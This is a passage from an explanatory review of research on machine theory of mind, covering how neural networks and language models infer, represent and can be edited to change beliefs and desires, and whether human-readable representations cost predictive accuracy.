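The Bayesian model is given the fact that pedestrians take nearly the shortest path, and its starting probabilities come from how often each pedestrian has visited each place. It infers only the destination, so the comparison doesn't test a full Bayesian theory of mind. The structured network was slightly better halfway along the path for familiar pedestrians, but worse for new ones.

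The large gap at the full path is weak evidence about how well the models infer minds, because the last point on the path is the destination itself. The Bayesian model makes good use of that point, but the network averages information from every point, so the last one hardly stands out. This also explains why most of the networks did worse with the full path than with 90% of it.

The desire head learned the pedestrians' preferences fairly well, but the belief head was weak. It inferred 76% of the beliefs correctly, while always answering "open" would have been correct for 86%, because the pedestrians believed so few places were closed. On the trips used to select the final network, the belief head's F-score for detecting beliefs that a place was closed was 33.3%. Doering and colleagues point out that always answering "open" scores 0% on this measure, but always answering "closed" would score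 about 24%, so 33.3% is only a modest improvement.

The F-score had reached 40% early in training, then fell as the network got better at predicting destinations. Doering and colleagues think the belief head became less accurate about beliefs as its output became more useful to the goal head. If so, training a named variable to be useful for prediction can make it a less accurate measure of what it is named after.

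They also simulated pedestrians with many more false beliefs. The F-score on test trips rose from 39% to 52%, which they take as a sign that the original problem was mostly a lack of examples. I would put less weight on this result, since always answering "closed" would score 46% in the new simulation.

### Changing a pedestrian's mind

Editing the inferred desires worked quite well. When the researchers replaced a pedestrian's desires with those of someone who wanted food, the network shifted its predictions towards places to eat. Halfway along the path, the average shift towards the new category was 34 percentage points when the researchers wrote the desires by hand, and about 15 when they averaged the network's own estimates for other trips.

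Edits to beliefs had a much smaller effect. In this simulator, a pedestrian never sets out for a place it thinks is closed, so marking the true destination as closed should have reduced its probability to zero. Instead, the probability fell by an average of only 1.5 percentage points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 for new ones. When the researchers averaged each pedestrian's trips before testing for significance, only the drop for new pedestrians was clearly significant.

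Training seems to have put little pressure on the network to use the beliefs it inferred, since a version without a belief head predicted destinations about equally well. Doering and colleagues reply that the belief head is there so that people can ask what a pedestrian who thought a place was closed would do. But anyone using it to plan for a café's closure would get a badly wrong answer.

In a harder test, the researchers also changed the simulated pedestrian's beliefs or desires and let it choose a new destination. The edited network's first choice matched the pedestrian's in 6% to 9% of cases after a change in beliefs and in 9% to 22% after a change in desires. Even a perfect observer would often be wrong, because the pedestrian's choice is partly random.

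Researchers can run these checks only because they can change a simulated mind one belief at a time. A method whose belief edits fail on such simple minds probably won't do better with people.

A success would be less informative, because the simulator generates behaviour from the same structure of beliefs and desires that the network assumes. Its pedestrians also have one destination per trip and beliefs that never change along the way, which may not be true of real pedestrians. For tests on real people, Doering and colleagues suggest natural experiments. If a transport company announces a disruption at a known time, researchers can check whether editing the corresponding belief changes the predictions in the same way that people's routes changed.

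### Beliefs inside language models

Language models have no built-in variable for each belief, so researchers have to look for beliefs in the models' internal activity. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) used stories. In one, a barista named Noor fills a jug with oat milk, a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or doesn't.

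They studied the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. For each head, they trained a probe, a simple formula that uses the head's activity to predict whether a statement about the milk is true. In the model Mistral-7B, probes on many heads could predict what was really in the jug. Only a few heads had probes that could predict what Noor believed, but those probes were over 80% accurate.

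A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, Zhu and colleagues shifted the activity of the best heads in the direction that meant "Noor thinks this is true, but it isn't". The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after the shift.

| Model | Noor's belief is true | Noor's belief is false | Both versions of the story right |
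|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, before | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral-7B, after | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B, before | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-7B, after | 63 | 74 | 38 |

Random shifts made little difference, so the direction of the shift mattered. But only Mistral became much better at telling the two versions apart. DeepSeek mostly became more likely to answer as if Noor were mistaken, which improved its answers to one version and worsened them for the other. These are small, old models, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes evidence that representations of beliefs become more reliable with size and with training to follow instructions.

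Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) make a more precise edit in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. In one of their stories, Bob fills a container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee. The question is what Carla believes her container holds. The researchers suspected that the model, Llama-3-70B, first works out the position of the answer, here the second drink, and only later retrieves the word "coffee".

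To test this, they copied some of the model's activity from another story, in which tea was both the first drink and the correct answer. If the copied activity contained the answer itself, the model should say "tea". If it contained only a pointer to the first drink, the model should say "beer", which is wrong in both stories. Copying activity from the middle layers produced "beer", and copying it from later layers produced "tea", as they had predicted.

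They also found a separate signal for whether one character could see what the other did. Copying this signal from a story in which the character could see changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink. The stories were very simple, though, and the tests included only those the model already answered correctly.

Looking up a drink by its position doesn't seem specific to reasoning about minds. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) tested this directly in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, mainly with Qwen2.5-14B. One group of attention heads signals that a character's belief no longer matches the world, and a later group retrieves the answer. The same heads do this for an outdated photograph and for lists in Python. A copied list keeps its old values when the original changes, much as Sally keeps her old belief when Anne moves the marble.

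The signals are partly interchangeable. Sahin and colleagues found the direction that separates outdated photographs from current ones, then shifted the heads in that direction while the model answered questions about beliefs. This changed the answers slightly more than shifting the heads in the direction calculated from beliefs. The belief signal transferred less well to questions about code, where it had only 36% as much effect as the code signal.

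"Outdated information heads" would be a better name for these heads than "belief heads", but a researcher who used only false-belief stories would probably have chosen the latter. That name would have seemed accurate, and edits would have worked as expected. However, someone who disabled the heads to stop a model from tracking users' beliefs might also damage its ability to write code. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model has other mechanisms specific to beliefs.

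*Mechanist* (2026), named after the AI system that did the research, reports "belief heads" in two other families of language models, Pythia and OLMo, and tests their role by disabling them. Testing the same heads on photographs and code would show whether "belief heads" is an accurate name.

### Does legibility cost accuracy?

A legible observer is one whose inferences people can read. It has to express them in terms that people chose, which may leave out something important. *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind* (Oguntola, Hughes and Sycara, 2021) found both a benefit and a drawback to legibility, using records of real people who had ten minutes to rescue injured victims from a damaged building in the video game Minecraft. A neural network predicted which room or victim each player would go to next.

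Oguntola and colleagues trained one layer of the network so that each named concept had its own number. The ten concepts covered the time on the clock, what was in view and what the researchers had told the player. For example, some players didn't know that a beep meant a victim was nearby.

| Concepts in the network | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 73.0% |
| All ten | 84.0% |
| All but what the player had been told | 69.2% |
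| Only what was in view | 41.2% |

The full set improved the predictions, but perhaps not because people could read it. The labels for what players had been told gave the network extra information during training, and no control used the same labels without the readable layer. The test was also small, with about 15 of the 75 recorded missions. The drop to 41.2% is harder to explain, because the layer still had at least seven numbers free to represent anything else. Starting from a network that had already learned the task raised this figure to 54.9%.

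Most of these concepts describe the player's circumstances rather than the player's mind, but they could still be useful. If a prediction depended heavily on a player not knowing what the beep meant, a helper could tell the player. But Oguntola and colleagues did not test whether editing a concept changes the prediction correctly, leaving that to future work.

The choice of concepts mattered less in the cooking game in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*. The program did slightly better with 44 named intentions than with 11 or 6, perhaps because a short list puts different strategies under the same name.

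The simulated pedestrians provide a better comparison because the control had the same labels. The structured network beat the control in the main tests, including when the pedestrians had combinations of false beliefs absent from training. But when Doering and colleagues retrained both networks from five random starting points, the control was right on 25.3% of trips and the structured network on 19.6%. With more false beliefs in the simulation, the two were about equal. So there is no consistent evidence that making the goal head use named beliefs and desires helps or hurts.

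The clearest evidence of a cost comes from Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *ToM2Vec*. They trained a language model to predict what its partner in a game was thinking, in the form of ten vectors that people can't read. During training, the partner was another copy of the same model. The program recorded the partner's internal activity at ten points in its reasoning, z₁ to z₁₀, and trained the first model to produce similar vectors, ẑ₁ to ẑ₁₀, from what it could see. The training error was

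1 − (1/10) Σ cos(ẑₖ, zₖ)

where cos is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. In a real game, the model first produces its ten vectors, then uses them as it reasons and chooses an action.

The table shows average scores in the cooking game Overcooked.

| What the model has | Score |
|---|---|
| No training in modelling its partner | 94.7 |
| Training to write a summary of the partner's reasoning | 97.6 |
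| Training to produce the ten vectors | 106.7 |
| The partner's actual thoughts | 117.7 |

The vectors also did better than the written summaries in negotiation, leading to a deal in 71% of games compared with 64%. Sivakumaran and colleagues think this is because a written summary usually gives only one guess about the partner, while vectors can represent several possibilities at once.

The vectors seem to carry information about the partner's mind. A model trained to produce them answered more multiple-choice questions correctly than the model trained on summaries, both about what the partner wanted (62% versus 59%) and about what the partner thought the model was trying to do (52% versus 47%). A person could learn something by asking the model, but its answer may not describe what guided its actions. Nobody has tried to change a single belief in the vectors.

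The comparison also doesn't show that words are the problem. MindZero writes its hypotheses in words but gives each one a probability, and it was much more helpful with several hypotheses than with one. A fairer test of legibility would compare the ten vectors with a written list of hypotheses and their probabilities.
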